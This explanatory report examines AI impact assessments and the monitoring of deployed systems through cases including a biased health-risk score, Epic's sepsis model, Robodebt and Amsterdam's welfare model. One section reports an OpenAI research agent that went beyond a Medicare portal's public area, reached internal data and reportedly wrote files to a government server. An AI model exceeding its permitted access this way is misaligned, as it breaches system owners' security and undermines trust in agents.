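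*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses past incidents to make the lists more realistic. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as the technology, the setting and the users, and on the wording of the descriptions. It then recommends the five most relevant incidents and suggests how something similar could happen with the new product. Participants in a 21-person study considered a broader range of risks and used more evidence from incidents. They also proposed further points of comparison, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

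A language model rated RiskLens's recommendations better than a generic system's in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared later. After the team added 13 features based on participants' suggestions, the figure was 91.4%. However, a language model had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the system, so these results mostly measure how closely one model's relevance ratings match another's. Tang and colleagues checked a sample against human judgements, but did not check whether the products later caused the harms that RiskLens suggested.

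### What assessments are worth without proven accuracy

None of these studies measures how accurately impact assessments forecast harm, and a study that does may not exist yet. Critics have good evidence that many forecasts are short, familiar or copied, but neither they nor defenders have shown whether careful assessments predict what happens.

The case for impact assessments rests mainly on benefits other than accurate prediction. Canada's questionnaire requires a department to name a responsible official, explain why it wants to automate a decision and publish its answers. If an automated benefits system later refuses people wrongly, a journalist or an appeal body can find out whether anyone had considered that possibility. Someone with authority who reads an assessment can also stop the project. At NeurIPS in 2020, reviewers referred 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. Four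 were rejected, and seven were accepted only on condition that their impact statements were revised or problematic data was removed, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) similarly argues that assessments must describe impacts that closely resemble real harms and that somebody must be able to compel changes, neither of which publication alone provides. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed Canada's public register of 409 government AI systems, which is separate from the impact assessments. It found that the entries describe technical functions but systematically leave out how officials use their judgement and deal with uncertainty. A reader of such a register would learn that a benefits model exists without learning how often officers overrule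 it.

Forecasts would be easier to check if they included a probability, a measurable event and a date. The recruiters in Jabarian and Henkel's trial predicted fewer job offers and worse retention after AI interviews, and the trial could show that they were wrong because it measured both. A benefits department could write that there is a 20% chance that appeal bodies will overturn more than one in ten refusals in the first year. One such forecast reveals little about how well calibrated officials are, but several hundred would show it.

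Such forecasts would still be performative. If the department responds to the 20% forecast by having officers review every refusal, and few appeals then succeed, the forecast may look exaggerated even though it led to the review that prevented wrong refusals. Making separate forecasts with and without the review, as in Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example, would reduce this problem. Successful appeals are also only a proxy for wrong refusals, because they exclude applicants who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal.

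## What monitoring and case reports show about systems in use

Once a system is in use, people can compare its designer's forecasts with what happens, either continuously through monitoring or afterwards by investigating a particular case. The five cases below include machine-learning models, a fixed rule and a language-model agent. The designer found the problem in some cases, while patients' records, angry letters or a court case revealed it in others.

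### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses, and they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. The manufacturer of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It expected costs to be a good proxy for need, because sicker people generally receive more care. At one large hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

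*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at that hospital with their later health. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The team then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

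A manufacturer that monitored only costs would have seen little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of obstacles to getting care and worse treatment by the health system. The score therefore predicted spending accurately but understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

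The researchers found the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' health records, which outsiders rarely get. The patients entered the dataset between 2013 and 2015, at least four years before publication. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients by 84%. This test used existing data, so it measured how well the new score reflects illness, not whether anyone became healthier.

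### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Epic, which supplies software to American hospitals, released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found an AUC of only 0.63. As noted earlier, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It could have helped most with sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, and it identified 183 of them, equal to 7% of all sepsis patients. The results appeared about three years after the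 model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies and got an AUC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not an exception.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. In 2024, the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reported that the model did no better than chance in a further test that used only data from before patients had received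 treatment or medical tests.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently in the background on the same patients. False alarms remain common with the new version. At a cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cutoff needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

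### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used a fixed rule instead of machine learning. The government expected the package that contained it to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The system compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared to the welfare agency every two weeks. If a person did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

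Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $500 for every fortnight. She then seems to have had undeclared earnings while on benefits, and the system may bill her for money she was entitled to.

This consequence was foreseeable. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes 2014 advice, given before the scheme began, that averaging might conflict with the law and produce wrong debts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to average most people's incomes. The government launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed, had debts based on averaging.

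The people who received the debts discovered the problem, and by December 2016 newspapers and welfare groups were describing it in detail. But in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, accepted the departments' assurances and reported that the debts were accurate. Tribunal members overturned individual debts because averaging could not prove that a person owed anything. The welfare agency corrected those cases and kept averaging for everyone else. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court.

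The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth $1.751 billion. The Conversation reports a second settlement, of $475 million, in September 2025. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions for experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit the decisions. The Ombudsman's experience suggests that such a body should be able to test the decisions itself rather than rely on the agency's description of them.

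### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to prevent harm. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation, using 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a problem in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In its public register, the city promised to decide after a pilot whether the method was better for residents.

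Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The comparison depends on which measure is used, as the figures for the original model show.

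| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fare worse on the last one, because a flag on a Dutch person is more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that it should spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases that ran against the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and most of the gap disappeared.

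In a pilot from June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all new applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be flagged wrongly. Women were 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found something hardly changed. The city discovered these problems itself because it had set its goals in advance and measured the results. It announced the end of the project in late November 2023.

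Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts as saying that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience mostly supports this, although the first test detected one bias before it affected anybody. That test could not detect the reversed bias, which appeared only when the retrained model was used on new applicants.

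### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia went beyond the public part of a Medicare statistics portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Both sides say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records.

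EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the portal access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September. Services Australia, which received the notice, had run Robodebt under an earlier name. The public learned of the breach two weeks after the notice. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports Albanese's anger at the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government as well. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that three other government systems may have been affected. For the 84 days before the notice, the agency could not use OpenAI's information to close the security gap or check those systems.

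### What to log and how to notice a change

Monitoring depends on a log that links each decision to its outcome. For each case, the log should record the system's inputs, version and output, what staff did next, and what happened to the person. If the staff's response is missing, nobody can tell a bad warning from a good one that a nurse ignored. The manufacturer of the health score could have detected its bias from health records, but not from the costs it was trained to predict.

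Final outcomes arrive late, so monitoring usually starts with quantities that are available immediately, such as the kinds of people applying and the share the system flags. Suppose a city receives 2,000 welfare applications a month and its model normally flags 7% of them. With $n$ applications and a normal rate $p$, the flagged share varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

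or about 0.57 percentage points here. A common rule raises an alarm when the share is more than three standard deviations from normal, which in this case means below 5.3% or above 8.7%. For a minority group with 100 applications a month, the upper limit is 14.7%. The model could start flagging twice as many people in that group, and a single month's figures would probably not trigger an alarm.

Small, lasting changes are easier to detect by adding them up. If $x_t$ is the share flagged in month $t$, the monitor can keep a running total

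$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-p-k),$$

where $k$ is an allowance for chance variation. Suppose the true share rises from 7% to 8%, which the three-deviation rule would usually miss. With an allowance of 0.5 points, the total grows by about half a point a month. An alarm set at 2.5 points would typically sound after about six months.

These methods compare the present with the past, so they can't detect a system that was wrong from the start. The health score could have run for decades without triggering an alarm. But in Amsterdam, simply comparing the training data with caseworkers' decisions might have given an early warning. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had probably set the model's cutoff too low.

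Monitoring a system also requires something to compare it with. Amsterdam's model replaced the manual process during the pilot, so the city could not see how caseworkers would have handled the same applications. The four health systems kept the old sepsis model running silently, which allowed a direct comparison of the two versions' predictions. A city could make a similar comparison by sending a small random share of applications to caseworkers without showing them the score.

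Logs contain only what their designer decided to record. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that safety arises from the interaction between a system, its users and the institutions around it, so developers need ways for affected people to report problems to them. By contrast, Robodebt's designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. This saved staff time but also removed a quick way to learn that the debts were wrong.

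### When prevention looks like failure

Preventing harm can make a useful model look inaccurate, as in the earlier example of the heart-attack drug. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without early treatment. Nurses treat all 100 and prevent 30 cases. The log then contains only 10 cases of shock among 100 alerts, so the model seems to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%.

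If the hospital retrains the model on this log, the model will learn that such patients are at fairly low risk. It may then stop flagging them, nurses may stop treating them early, and the 30 prevented cases may return.

A model that had become bad at identifying patients in danger could produce the same log. Suppose it flags 100 patients, including only 10 of the 60 in danger, and all 10 go into shock despite early treatment, as before. Among the other 900 patients, 20 go into shock with the useful model and 50 with the bad one, bringing the hospital totals to 30 and 60. Counting outcomes for everyone, flagged or not, therefore helps distinguish a useful model from a bad one. But the total can also change because sicker patients arrive or doctors improve, so a comparison group is needed to determine whether the model made the difference.

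Before researchers use later outcomes to judge a prediction, they have to check whether decisions based on the prediction changed those outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests to rule out a large effect of the extra-care programme on patients' health. If the programme had made high-scoring patients much healthier, their scores would have looked too high.

A related distortion could affect the sepsis comparison. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, adding a case that would otherwise have gone uncounted. Only the new version's alerts reached staff, so this would make the new version look better than the old one. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems,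 which suggests the distortion was not large.

### Duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The aim is to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements. This check is narrower than evaluating the system's consequences, because a system can meet every requirement and still leave people worse off than the process it replaced.

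Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. Providers must then investigate, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

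Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so in practice the duties will start when the EU's postponed rules for those systems take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models are already required to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, under a separate duty in Article 55.

The Act's 15-day limit starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors poorly gets more time. If the limit started on the day of the breach, OpenAI's 84-day delay would have far exceeded it. The rule also suits sudden events better than gradual ones. The health score's algorithm worked as its designers intended, so it is hard to name a day when its manufacturer should have reported an incident.

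The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long collected incident reports and controlled changes to devices. Manufacturers must normally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. For devices that use AI, a manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates. The plan specifies what may change, how the manufacturer will test each change and what results it must achieve. An approved plan lets the manufacturer correct a model without a new application each time, but it can cover only the kinds of change that the manufacturer anticipated.

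### What a case can establish, and what a count cannot

A single well-documented case can prove that an outcome is possible and trace how it came about. Before 2026, a designer might not have thought that a request for healthcare statistics could end with an intrusion into a government portal. Now any designer of a research agent can test for it. Case reports are one of the few remedies for limited awareness because they add possibilities that nobody had considered. How an outcome came about matters as much as the outcome itself. If the manufacturer of the health score had known only that the score was biased, it would not have known what to fix. Learning that the bias came from predicting costs led directly to a better target.

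Case reports alone can't establish how often an outcome occurs. The Medicare breach might be one failure in a thousand similar research tasks or one in a hundred million, and the appropriate response depends on which. The FDA gives users of its public database of medical device reports the same warning, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many times people used each device.

Incident databases have the same weakness. The collection that Tang, Zhang and Huang used for RiskLens in 2026 contained 2,034 incidents from around the world. The first sepsis model failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis at a single hospital system in less than a year. Many were treated promptly anyway, so not all of these failures caused harm. But few such failures would become separate entries in a database, because nobody at the bedside would notice a missing alert. Robodebt, which affected hundreds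 of thousands of people, could be recorded as a single entry.

Reporting also depends on who is willing to look for problems. Amsterdam handed over its code and results when reporters asked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A count of biases that governments had found in their own systems would make Amsterdam look the worst of the three. Similarly, once Article 73 takes effect, the number of reported incidents in Europe will probably rise even if the systems become safer.

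Case reports also rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Robodebt is an exception, because the law defined the correct debt and officials could work it out from payslips. In Amsterdam, the city's figures showed that caseworkers were already more likely to wrongly investigate women than men before the pilot. A report on the pilot alone would suggest that the model had introduced this discrimination.

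A regulator who wants to know how often a system errs can check a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody complained about. If investigators checked 300 refusals of benefits and found 12 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%. To compare the system with caseworkers, they would have to check a similar sample of caseworkers' refusals of comparable applications.
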